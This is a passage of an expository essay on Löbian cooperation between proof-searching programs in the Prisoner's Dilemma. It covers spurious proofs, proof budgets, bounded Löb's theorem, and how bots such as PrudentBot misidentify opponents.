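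Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but the claim about the ten holds only because the agent takes the five. Thinking longer doesn't help, because the agent has proved something true. Slepnev worked out an earlier example in the post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* and credited Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal in which an agent considers what follows logically from its own algorithm choosing each option.

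*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) calls the general pattern a "self-endorsement hazard". If a policy can conclude that a claim would be correct if the policy accepted it, the policy will accept the claim.

### An opponent that copies the agent's move

The same thing happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma. ConsequenceBot is the five-and-ten agent adapted to this game, and CopyBot is an opponent that runs it and copies its move:

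```
ConsequenceBot(X):
    search for a proof in PA of a statement of the form
        "if I cooperate, I earn x, and if I defect, I earn y"
        with y greater than x
    if there is one: return D
    otherwise: return C

CopyBot(X):
    run X(CopyBot) and return the same move
```

ConsequenceBot never runs its opponent, so CopyBot's simulation of it finishes as long as ConsequenceBot has a proof budget. A program earns 2 by cooperating with CopyBot and 0 by defecting, so ConsequenceBot should cooperate. To see why it doesn't, let P be the statement "if ConsequenceBot cooperates, it earns −1, and if it defects, it earns 0".

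1. Suppose that PA proves P. ConsequenceBot then finds this proof, or another one that favours defection, and defects.
2. CopyBot copies the move, so both programs earn 0. The part of P about defecting is therefore true.
3. ConsequenceBot does not cooperate, so the part of P about cooperating is true as well.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if P has a proof, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

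ConsequenceBot therefore defects, and both programs earn 0 when they could have earned 2. The payoffs in P, −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, are the same ones a program faces against DefectBot. ConsequenceBot has treated a conditional cooperator as a fixed program, and its payoff of 0 matches what it proved.

FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with CopyBot. They search for proofs of what the opponent does in particular matches, without evaluating what would follow from a move they might not make.

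### Search order and proof budget

An unlimited search always finds the proof of P, but a limited one needs a budget large enough for a bounded version of Löb's theorem to apply. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the size of the necessary budget as an open problem, even for two copies of FairBot. A ConsequenceBot whose budget is too small to find any proof in favour of defecting would cooperate with CopyBot and earn 2, so a longer search can make it do worse.

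ConsequenceBot is also lopsided because it looks only for reasons to defect. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge using the same trick in their five-and-ten agent. A fairer program would accept any proof of what both moves earn and play the move with the higher proven payoff. Its move would depend on which proof it found first. If it tried short proofs first, it would probably do well against CopyBot, since a proof that cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 0 takes only a few lines.

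But Slepnev's post shows how a spurious proof can become the shorter one. Suppose CopyBot does pages of irrelevant calculation before cooperating, but none before defecting. A genuine proof that cooperating earns 2 has to follow the whole calculation. The spurious proof can skip it, because it only needs to show that the agent does not cooperate. A programmer could accidentally make the agent find the spurious proof first by telling it to start with the moves that are easiest to analyse.

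*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) identifies exactly which search orders cause trouble for a simple class of agents. For each move, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove the move yields. It then plays the move with the highest recorded payoff. An oracle tells the agent whether a proof exists, so it doesn't need a budget for proof search.

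Suppose such an agent breaks ties by cooperating. By Benson-Tilsen's theorem, it defects against CopyBot exactly when the first payoff it checks is −1 for cooperating and something higher for defecting. To see why, suppose PA proved that the agent will not cooperate. PA would then also prove every claim about what cooperating earns, so the agent would record −1, the first payoff it checks for cooperating. It would record at least 0 for defecting, so it would defect. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent will not cooperate. With four possible payoffs, there are 16 ways to choose the first payoff checked for each of the two moves, and three of them make the agent defect against CopyBot.

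### Why the opposite mistake requires a false theorem

An agent would mistake CopyBot for CooperateBot only if it proved that cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3. Acting on this proof, it would defect, CopyBot would defect too, and the agent would earn 0. The statement "if I defect, I earn 3" would then be false, so an agent with a sound proof system never finds this proof.

The two mistakes differ because a spurious proof can give the wrong payoff only for a move that the agent does not make. When the agent makes a move, the "if" part of the statement about that move is true, so a sound proof must give the real payoff. An agent with a sound proof system may reject the better move, but it always gets the payoff it proved for the move it makes.

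Consistency alone prevents the system from proving that defecting against CopyBot earns 3. If the system did prove this, the agent would defect, and PA could prove from both programs' calculations that the agent earns 0, so the system would be inconsistent.

An agent can earn the payoff it proved it would get and still be exploited, because that payoff may be bad. In Slepnev's example, the agent relies on a separate program to find a proof that some move earns u and that any other move would earn at most u. The agent checks the proof and, if it is valid, makes that move.

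Suppose the opponent is DefectBot, and the supplier looks for a proof that the agent earns −1 if it cooperates and at most −1 if it defects. If the supplier finds this proof, the agent cooperates and earns −1, so the first claim is true. The second is vacuously true because the agent does not defect. The whole statement is therefore true if it has a proof, so by Löb's theorem it has one. The agent cooperates with DefectBot and earns −1, although it could have earned 0 by defecting.

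The post concludes that a proof searcher needs to do more than return only valid arguments, since valid arguments can lead the agent to choose any action. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) treats this as a weakness that an adversary could exploit, and adds that an agent could also come across such a proof by itself. FairBot does not have this weakness, because no supplier can produce a valid proof that DefectBot cooperates.

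### What one false theorem does

FairBot's safety still depends on its proof system. Levine requires only that whatever PA proves about the outputs of the programs in the match be true. A program could accept a false statement because one of its axioms is false, or because a bug in its proof checker lets it accept an invalid proof.

Suppose that the checker wrongly accepts a single false statement, and that the program does not use this statement in any other proof. The damage is then limited:

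| Program | False statement accepted | Opponent | Move | Earns | Should have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | DefectBot cooperates with FairBot | DefectBot | C | −1 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | DefectBot cooperates with PrudentBot | DefectBot | C | −1 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | CooperateBot | C | 2 | 3 |

PrudentBot's probe gives no protection in the middle row, because DefectBot really does defect against DefectBot. In the bottom row, PrudentBot mistakes CooperateBot for a conditional cooperator. This mistake lowers its payoff by one unit but does not let anyone exploit it, because its search for a proof that the opponent cooperates still works.

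The damage is much worse if the program can use the false statement as a step in other proofs. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so adding the axiom that DefectBot cooperates with FairBot produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows in a few lines. FairBot would find a proof that any opponent cooperates, and PrudentBot would find both of the proofs it needs. Both programs would cooperate with everyone, as they do at stage 0 of the stage-by-stage calculation. Any opponent that noticed the bad axiom could defect and earn 3.

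Some false axioms cause no contradiction. A FairBot with the axiom that PA is inconsistent still defects against DefectBot, and makes mistakes only against opponents whose moves depend on something no finite calculation can settle. If every program in a match is certain to finish, a consistent system that contains PA never proves anything false about their moves, because PA can prove the result of any calculation that finishes.

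Bugs in the proof checker are a more practical worry. Duclaux and colleagues had language models write most of their 159,000 lines of Lean. Lean's kernel, a small central checker, examines every proof, so they do not have to trust the models. They must still trust an existing library of mathematical logic and ten definitions of their own, including those of a program and a proof's length.

A kernel cannot check whether a theorem means what its reader thinks it means. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2026) describes language models that replace the original problem with an easier one and prove that instead, without showing that the two are equivalent. In a program game, a model could produce a valid proof that a slightly different opponent cooperates. FairBot would then cooperate with the real opponent even if that opponent defected. Duclaux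 and colleagues reduce this risk by requiring every theorem about the outcome of a match to follow a fixed template, which their software enforces.

### Mistaking CooperateBot for a conditional cooperator

An agent with a sound system can still treat CooperateBot as a conditional cooperator. It seems obvious that a program should cooperate if it can prove that its opponent cooperates if and only if it does. The basic program in *loebian cooperation version 2* follows this rule, since it cooperates if it finds a proof that both players make the same move. Against CooperateBot, the rule leads to cooperation:

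1. Suppose that PA proves that the program cooperates. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so it proves that the two moves are the same.
2. The program finds a proof of this and cooperates.
3. So if PA proves that the program cooperates, then it does cooperate. PA can establish this, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that the program cooperates.

The program earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. It correctly proved that CooperateBot cooperates if and only if the program does, but in arithmetic, "if and only if" means only that two statements are both true or both false. The proof doesn't show that CooperateBot would have defected if the program had. To choose correctly, the program needed a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if it had moved differently.

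One way to block this argument is to add a rule, checked before the others, that makes the program defect if it finds a proof that it will cooperate. The revised program exploits CooperateBot and still cooperates with CopyBot and with its own copy. But it and FairBot now defect against each other, because FairBot needs a proof in PA that the program will cooperate, and the new rule makes the program defect whenever such a proof exists.

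### Playing chicken

Vladimir Nesov proposed a similar rule for agents that look for proofs about payoffs. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not make some move. If it can, it immediately makes that move. This is called playing chicken with the universe, because the agent is ready to contradict any proof about what it will not do.

If the agent's system is sound, it never finds such a proof, since the proof would be false. The rule therefore never applies, but it does get rid of the spurious proof about CopyBot. PA proves that cooperating with CopyBot earns 2. If PA also proved that cooperating earns −1, the two results together would prove that the agent does not cooperate. The agent would then cooperate and make PA unsound. So the agent can prove only the correct payoffs:

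| Opponent | Proved payoff for cooperating | Proved payoff for defecting | Move | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 | D | 3 |
| DefectBot | −1 | 0 | D | 0 |
| CopyBot | 2 | 0 | C | 2 |

An agent with a proof budget has to search further when it applies Nesov's rule than when it looks for payoffs. Otherwise, it might find two short proofs about cooperating that contradict each other and miss the slightly longer proof that combines them.

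The argument behind the rank-0 theorem also rules out cooperation with FairBot under this rule. In the stage-by-stage calculation, the rule makes the agent defect at stage 0 or stage 1, where the agent still counts as having a proof that it will not defect. FairBot then defects at every later stage, and the agent earns at most 0.

Benson-Tilsen also has reservations because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself, an agent that could rewrite its own code might not keep the rule, and the rule is hard to adapt to agents that reason with probabilities.

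### Looking for the best payoff first

An agent can get the same protection by choosing its search order carefully. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that starts with the best possible outcome and tries to prove that one of its moves leads there. If it finds no proof, it tries the next best outcome, and so on. Against CopyBot, it finds no proof that either move earns 3, then proves that cooperating earns 2, so it cooperates.

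This order has the same effect as Nesov's rule. If PA proved that the agent will not make some move, it would also prove that the move earns 3, because any claim about what happens if the agent makes that move would be true. The agent would then make the move and contradict the proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that when the designer knows only which moves and payoffs are possible, checking every move for the best payoff first is the only order that guarantees the best result for the simple agents described above.

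Soares and Fallenstein point out that the protection works only when the agent is reasoning about its own choice. Suppose we use the same procedure to find the best move for DefectBot against another DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot does not cooperate, so it also proves "if DefectBot cooperates, it earns 3". The procedure therefore recommends cooperating, which would have earned −1. DefectBot does not follow the recommendation, so nothing contradicts the spurious proof.

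### Uncertainty, exploration and proof length

Perhaps an agent should never be certain what it will do. An agent that uses probabilities could calculate its expected payoff given that it cooperates. This calculation divides by zero if the agent is certain that it will defect, but a small chance of cooperating makes the answer well defined.

Demski and Garrabrant reply that the answer may still be a bad one. They imagine an agent that almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to turn out badly because it would be malfunctioning if it went that way. This is no reason to think that the right-hand path itself is worse.

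The agent could instead occasionally choose its move at random and learn from the results. This works if the opponent responds to a rare random move as it would to a regular one. But suppose that an agent defects at random 5 per cent of the time, and its opponent cooperates with every program that cooperates at least 90 per cent of the time. The agent earns 3 whenever it defects and 2 whenever it cooperates, just as it would against CooperateBot. If it concludes that it should always defect, the opponent will defect too, and the agent will earn 0. So exploration can lead to a mistake that a sound proof system rules out.

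Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example in which someone applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might overlook a single unpredictable theft but would not hire someone who steals as a matter of policy.

Another idea is to use proof length to distinguish real consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against a conjecture of this kind by Scott Garrabrant. In its example, an agent chooses between action 1, which pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and action 2, which always pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that doing so pays 10.

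PA cannot prove that action 1 yields 10, so the agent takes action 2. But PA has a short proof that action 1 would yield 0. If the agent took action 1, PA would have proved that it yields 10, and thereby proved its own consistency. PA can do that only if it is inconsistent, in which case action 1 yields 0. Yet PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would have yielded 10. The short proof gives the wrong answer about what would have happened.

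Soares and Fallenstein concluded in 2014 that nobody had a satisfactory account of such counterfactuals, and they were unsure whether one exists. Benson-Tilsen hoped that a theory of uncertainty about unproved mathematical statements would help. Levine describes one such theory, logical induction, which assigns each statement a probability and adjusts it as new proofs appear. An agent could use these probabilities to estimate how likely its opponent is to cooperate. But CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate with an agent that provably cooperates, so the agent could not tell from a high probability of cooperation which of them it was facing.

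## Proof searches that fail or run out

An agent can misidentify its opponent simply by failing to find a proof it needs. If PrudentBot cannot prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, it defects, as it would against CooperateBot. A conditional cooperator will usually defect in response, and both programs then earn 0. The statement PrudentBot needed to prove may be true but unprovable in its proof system, or the proof may be too long for PrudentBot's search budget.

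### FairBots in stronger systems

Let FairBot+1 be a FairBot that searches in PA+1 instead of PA. It is as safe as FairBot, and the two cooperate with each other. But PrudentBot defects against FairBot+1, because its probe of how the opponent plays against DefectBot runs in PA+1, which is one step too weak:

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot+1 against DefectBot | C | C | D | D | D |
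| PrudentBot against FairBot+1 | C | C | D | D | D |
| FairBot+1 against PrudentBot | C | C | C | D | D |

FairBot+1 ignores stage 0, so it has no moves to consider until stage 2, and it cooperates with DefectBot at stages 0 and 1. PrudentBot's probe also ignores stage 0, but FairBot+1's cooperation with DefectBot at stage 1 makes the probe fail from stage 2 on. PrudentBot then defects, FairBot+1 defects one stage later, and both programs earn 0.

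In terms of proofs, it takes PA+2 to prove that FairBot+1 defects against DefectBot, because the proof needs the consistency of PA+1.

PrudentBot makes the same moves at every stage against FairBot+1 as it does against CooperateBot. CooperateBot still cooperates, so PrudentBot earns 3, but FairBot+1 searches for a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, finds none and defects.

The same thing happens when two PrudentBots use neighbouring proof systems. Suppose one is the ordinary PrudentBot and the other runs its cooperation search in PA+1 and its probe in PA+2. The second bot cooperates with DefectBot at stages 0 and 1, as FairBot+1 does, so it fails the ordinary PrudentBot's probe, and both bots earn 0.

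Running the probe in PA+N for some large N fixes this, because the probe then accepts every FairBot that searches in a weaker system. The change has little downside for PrudentBot. CooperateBot still fails the probe, because no sound system proves that it defects against DefectBot. Other PrudentBots still accept the modified version, even if their own probes run in PA+1, because the modified version's defection against DefectBot depends only on its cooperation search, which is still in PA and fails at stage 1.

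But the author has to choose N in advance, and an opponent's author can choose a stronger system.

### Opponents that wait

A large N also does nothing for an opponent whose cooperation is itself hard to prove. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of such opponents, called WaitFairBot, with one member for each delay K:

```
WaitFairBot with delay K (X):
    if PA+K is inconsistent: return D
    search for a proof in PA+K that X(WaitFairBot) = C
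    if there is one: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

PA+K is consistent, so the first line never takes effect, and WaitFairBot cooperates exactly when PA+K proves that its opponent does. But the first line still affects what other programs can prove about WaitFairBot. It makes WaitFairBot defect at every stage up to and including K, whoever the opponent is. From stage K+1 on, WaitFairBot cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every earlier stage from K onwards.

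With a delay of 2, it plays as follows against FairBots in two different systems:

| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaitFairBot against a FairBot in PA+2 | D | D | D | C | D | D |
| The FairBot in PA+2 | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| WaitFairBot against a FairBot in PA+3 | D | D | D | C | C | C |
| The FairBot in PA+3 | C | C | C | C | C | C |

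The FairBot in PA+2 counts WaitFairBot's D at stage 2 and defects. The FairBot in PA+3 ignores stages 0 to 2, so it is still cooperating when WaitFairBot starts to cooperate. In general, a FairBot needs PA+(K+1) to cooperate with a WaitFairBot with delay K.

Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if the delay is long enough. They only sketch the proof, but it is short when written using the stages. Let X be such an agent.

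1. X defects against DefectBot, so there is some stage n from which its value in that match is always D.
2. Choose a delay K of at least n. Before stage K, WaitFairBot has defected against everyone, just as DefectBot has.
3. X's move at stage K depends only on what its opponent did at earlier stages. X therefore makes the same move against WaitFairBot at stage K as it would against DefectBot, which is D.
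4. WaitFairBot cooperates only if X has cooperated at stage K and at every stage since. It therefore defects at every later stage.

If X is unexploitable, as PrudentBot is, X also defects and both programs earn 0. PrudentBot has treated X, a conditional cooperator, like DefectBot because it failed to find a proof that X cooperates.

Moving that search to a stronger system helps against WaitFairBots up to a certain delay. But a PrudentBot whose cooperation search runs in PA+m cooperates with DefectBot up to stage m, so it fails the probe of any PrudentBot that probes in PA+m or below. By the argument above, a modal agent that achieved mutual cooperation with WaitFairBots of every delay would have to cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot does both, and loses 1 to every DefectBot.

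### The PsTitTatBot series

Some searches fail because the statement is false, and then no stronger system will help. The simulators that copy what their opponent does against the level below, starting from CooperateBot at level 0, are an example. Their inventor named them PsTitTatBot, for "pseudo tit for tat". PrudentBot exploits only level 0:

| PrudentBot against | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Settled |
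|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Level 1 | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| Level 2 | C | C | C | C | D | D |

Every level above 0 defects against DefectBot and passes the probe. PrudentBot's cooperation search fails because these opponents defect against it. Each level takes one stage longer to settle than the one below. A stronger probe would only move all these defections to later stages.

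The inventor presented the series as a case where a cleverer agent could beat PrudentBot, and other readers suggested how. One idea was an agent that finds out its opponent's level and cooperates only if that level is odd. It defects against level 0 and earns 3. Level 1 copies that defection while the agent cooperates, so the agent earns −1. Level 2 copies the cooperation while the agent defects, so the agent earns 3 again. The average is 1, which is better than PrudentBot's 0 at most levels but worse than the 2 that any agent earns by always cooperating.

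Another idea was to guess which level is most common. If that is level 1,000, an agent can cooperate with level 999 and defect against level 1,000, which will cooperate. The agent earns 3 by defecting, but level 1,001 copies the defection. A critic objected that none of these strategies is stable. In a population that exploits one level and cooperates with the next, the program at that next level earns 3 in every match and spreads.

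PrudentBot's defenders replied that CooperateBots occur naturally and the higher levels do not, so defecting against all of them is acceptable. This is easier to accept for level 0 than for level 630. An agent that meets level 630 has reason to suspect that level 631 is simulating it, in which case the agent's move decides how level 631 will treat it. Level 0 doesn't have to be CooperateBot, either. For any program, somebody can write a second one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first.

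### Löb's theorem with a proof budget

A real program has to stop searching at some point. A FairBot with budget k checks only proofs of at most k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues call this program DupocBot. If k is 5, no proof is short enough, so the program defects against everyone. It gets 3 against CooperateBot without having identified it as a cooperator.

It is not obvious that two such programs still cooperate when the budget is large. Löb's theorem shows that mutual cooperation is provable, but the proof of the theorem repeatedly moves from "φ has a proof" to "there is a proof that φ has a proof". Each such step lengthens the proofs, and the final proof might not fit in the budget.

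Critch uses a function E to track proof lengths. If a statement has a proof of k symbols, the system can prove in at most E(k) symbols that such a proof exists. The theorem also requires a computable function f, where f(k) limits the length of proofs.

Bounded Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Suppose that f(k) grows faster than E(c log k) for every constant c, and that the system proves, for all k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true". Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

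For two copies of FairBot, p(k) is the statement that a FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. The proof system can derive this implication from the program's code. The assumption therefore holds with f(k) = k, and FairBot cooperates with its copy for every budget above the threshold.

The proof fits because it is a general argument about all large k. The argument has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular budget only requires writing that number down, which takes about log k symbols in binary. A budget of 10^100 takes 333 binary digits. Critch therefore requires a system with compact numerals. Textbook versions of PA write 5 as SSSSS0, with one S for each unit, so the budget alone would be too long to appear in any proof the program could read.

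E must also not grow too fast. Critch argued informally that E should be roughly proportional to k in a well-designed proof system. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16, which is still slow enough. The proof takes up about 96,000 of their 159,000 lines of Lean.

Neither result establishes how large the budget must be in practice. Duclaux and colleagues show that a threshold exists without calculating it, and a bound of degree 16 allows it to be very large. Even without constant factors, (log k)^16 with logarithms to base 2 is greater than k for every budget from 3 to about 3.5 × 10^32 symbols. Checking a proof probably takes far less work than the bound allows, so FairBots with much smaller budgets may cooperate too.

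Another difficulty arises when two FairBots have different budgets. The text of a FairBot with budget n contains the number n, so if n is enormous, an opponent with a small budget may be unable to write down the statement it has to prove. Critch solves this by making the budget depend on the length of the opponent's text, ℓ. A program with parameter m searches through proofs of up to m + G(ℓ) symbols, where G is an increasing function. If E is proportional to its input, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is large enough. Any two programs that cooperate when they find such a proof will cooperate with each other, whoever wrote them, as long as both parameters exceed some threshold.

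### What it costs to prove that a search failed

These results all concern searches that succeed. Anyone can confirm that a search succeeded by checking the proof it found, but a failed search leaves nothing comparable to check. For a fixed budget of k symbols, one can always prove the failure by listing every text of up to k symbols and rejecting each one. With an alphabet of 50 symbols and a budget of only 100, that means about 10^170 texts. There may be much shorter proofs of the failure, and the behavior of a program like PrudentBot depends on how short they are.

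They cannot always fit within k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot:

```
AntiBot(X):
    search for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot(AntiBot) = D
    if there is one: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

1. Suppose that such a proof exists. AntiBot finds it and cooperates with its copy, so the system has proved something false. A sound system cannot do this.
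2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects. The statement it was looking for is true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer.
3. AntiBot defects only because its search failed. If the system could always prove such a failure, and the move that results from it, within k symbols, it would have a proof within k symbols that AntiBot defects. By step 2 there is none.

Nobody would submit AntiBot to a tournament, but the same thing happens between more natural programs. CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt, since it defects only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects. DupocBot does the reverse. The outcome between them was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues settled it for their system with an argument from symmetry:

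1. Take any proof and exchange C and D throughout. The axioms treat the two moves alike, so the result is a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with the same length.
2. Exchanging C and D in DupocBot gives CupodBot, and the other way round. Exchanging the moves in their match therefore produces the same match with the players' places swapped, so the two programs must make opposite moves.
3. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it cannot be the one that cooperates.

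DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the budget, so DupocBot earns 3 and CupodBot earns −1. Each program's search fails, even though the statement it is trying to prove is true, because the other's move depends on a failed search. The result is also an argument against having an agent cooperate when its search is inconclusive. CupodBot follows that policy, and DupocBot exploits it without being designed to.

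### Matches that depend on an open problem

AntiBot and CupodBot are cases where proving that a search fails takes more work than the search itself. Whether this is true in other cases depends on how long it takes to prove the consistency statement "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". A consistent system that contains PA proves this for each particular n, since there are finitely many texts to check. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the proof must have at least n^ε symbols, where ε is some fixed positive number. If ε were one half, ruling out a contradiction in every proof of up to a million symbols would take a proof of at least a thousand symbols. Duclaux and colleagues say it is still open whether a proof of about n symbols exists.

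One match that depends on this question is between DupocBot and CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with everyone except CupodBot:

```
CupodTrollBot(X):
    search for a proof of at most k symbols that X is the same text as CupodBot
    if there is one: return D
    otherwise: return C
```

DupocBot is not CupodBot, so CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates. DupocBot also cooperates if it can prove this within k symbols, which requires proving that a search with a budget of k has failed. If the proof fits, both programs earn 2. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and earns 3, while CupodTrollBot earns −1. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if it does fit, the system can show in about k symbols that it has no proof of a contradiction about k symbols long. Showing that the two programs cooperate would therefore settle the open question of whether the system can do this.

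DupocBot does better in this match if its search fails, because it then defects, and CupodTrollBot cooperates either way. With unlimited searches in PA, DupocBot is certain to defect. It would need a proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails, but an inconsistent PA would prove even that DupocBot is CupodBot, so such a proof would also show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

The Lean formalisation covers every pairing of twelve programs, including each program against its own copy. Of these 78 matches, Lean has verified the outcome of 69 for all sufficiently large budgets. For the remaining nine, it has verified what happens in each case, depending on whether certain proofs fit. All nine involve either DupocBot or CIMCIC, a relative of DupocBot that cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's:

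| Opponent | Rule | Undecided against |
|---|---|---|
| CupodTrollBot | cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is CupodBot | DupocBot, CIMCIC |
| DBot | runs its opponent against DefectBot and makes the opposite move | DupocBot, CIMCIC |
| EBot | defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise runs further tests | DupocBot, CIMCIC |
| DupocTrollBot | cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is DupocBot | CIMCIC |
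| CupodBot | cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects | CIMCIC |
| DIMDID | defects if it proves that its own defection implies its opponent's | DupocBot |

DBot never searches for proofs itself, but the same obstacle arises in its match with DupocBot. DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which DupocBot does because its proof search fails. To prove that DBot will cooperate, DupocBot therefore has to prove that its own search fails against DefectBot. If no such proof fits within the search limit, DupocBot or CIMCIC defects against a cooperating opponent in all nine matches. In their main population simulations, Duclaux and colleagues assume that no such proof fits, and they repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

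### PrudentBot with a proof budget

PrudentBot's probe asks for exactly the kind of proof that may not fit. To accept DupocBot, it must prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which means proving that DupocBot's search failed. Duclaux and colleagues define a PrudentBot that gives both of its searches the same budget k as its opponent's. Some of its payoffs depend on the open question:

| Opponent | If the proofs of failure do not fit | If they fit |
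|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| DupocBot | 0 | 2 |
| Its own copy | 0 | 2 |
| CupodBot | 3 | 0 |

If the proofs do not fit, this PrudentBot defects against all fourteen programs that Duclaux and colleagues tried it with. It exploits CooperateBot, but it also treats DupocBot and its own copy as fixed programs. The open question of whether the proofs fit does not affect its match with TitForTatBot (Duclaux and colleagues' name for level 1 of the PsTitTatBot series), because the two defect against each other either way.

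In the idealised setting, PrudentBot avoids this problem by running its probe in PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues remark that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. They do not work out what a larger budget would achieve, but it can take the place of the stronger system. Suppose that PrudentBot keeps a budget of k for its cooperation search and gives the probe a far larger one, enough to list and reject every text of up to k symbols. DupocBot, with its budget of k, can then prove that the probe will succeed:

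1. DupocBot's search against DefectBot either fails or succeeds.
2. If it fails, the list of rejected texts proves that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, and the probe's budget has room for the list.
3. If it succeeds, the system has a short proof that DefectBot cooperates. It is then inconsistent and proves everything within a few more lines, including that DupocBot defects against DefectBot.
4. In both cases, the probe finds the proof it needs.

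DupocBot doesn't need to establish which case holds, so it never has to prove that a search failed. The argument is the same for every k, so it fits within DupocBot's search limit once k is large, like the proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Both programs then cooperate by bounded Löb's theorem, as two DupocBots do. Two copies of this PrudentBot also cooperate, because each one defects against DefectBot as soon as its smaller search fails. This supports Barasz and colleagues' claim that all their theorems would hold for programs with limited searches, given the right parameters.

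The larger budget has the same limit as a probe in PA+N, because the programmer has to choose its size without knowing the opponent's budget. A proof that DupocBot's search failed also shows that the system has no contradiction of nearly that length, so Friedman and Pudlák's bound on proof length applies to it. If DupocBot's budget is large enough, every such proof is too long for the probe to find. PrudentBot then defects against a program that would have cooperated with it, and both earn 0.

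## Tests that an opponent can recognise, and acting under doubt

PrudentBot can misidentify an opponent even when its searches have enough resources and its proofs are correct. It tests how the opponent plays against DefectBot, but an opponent can recognise DefectBot's exact text and treat it differently from every other program. The opponent's move against DefectBot may therefore be no evidence of how it treats PrudentBot.

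### Opponents that recognise DefectBot

GuardedBot is CooperateBot with one exception, and LenientBot is FairBot with one exception:

```
GuardedBot(X):
    if X is the same text as DefectBot: return D
    otherwise: return C

LenientBot(X):
    if X is the same text as DefectBot: return C
    search for a proof in PA that X(LenientBot) = C
    if there is one: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

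PrudentBot gets both of them wrong:

| Opponent | Probe | PrudentBot's move | Opponent's move | PrudentBot earns | Could have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardedBot | succeeds | C | C | 2 | 3 |
| LenientBot | fails | D | D | 0 | 2 |

PA can compare texts, so it proves that GuardedBot cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. Both of PrudentBot's searches therefore succeed, so PrudentBot cooperates, although GuardedBot would have cooperated even if PrudentBot had defected. This mistake leaves PrudentBot with one unit less than it would have received by defecting.

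LenientBot is a conditional cooperator except against DefectBot, with which it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. No sound system can prove this of LenientBot, so PrudentBot defects. LenientBot finds no proof that PrudentBot will cooperate, so it defects too, and each program earns two units less than it could have.

Neither trick makes PrudentBot exploitable, because its cooperation search still concerns the match it is actually playing.

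Someone who intended to submit CooperateBot has a good reason to submit GuardedBot instead. GuardedBot earns 2 against PrudentBot and 0 against DefectBot, while CooperateBot earns −1 against both. GuardedBot does worse only against unusual programs such as TrollBot, which rewards programs for cooperating with DefectBot. GuardedBot is still easy to exploit, since a DefectBot with an added comment earns 3 against it.

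One reason to write LenientBot is that it does better than FairBot against TrollBot. LenientBot and TrollBot cooperate and earn 2 each, whereas FairBot and TrollBot earn 0 each. However, LenientBot earns 1 less than FairBot against each DefectBot and 2 less against each PrudentBot. It is therefore the better program to submit only if TrollBots outnumber PrudentBots by more than half the number of DefectBots.

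Some programs that match texts do not mislead the probe. DupocTrollBot cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, the FairBot with a proof budget. Duclaux and colleagues show that their PrudentBot defects against DupocTrollBot and earns 3. Defecting is correct here because DupocTrollBot checks only whether its opponent's text is DupocBot's, and would cooperate with PrudentBot whatever PrudentBot did. The probe goes wrong when a program's exception is for DefectBot.

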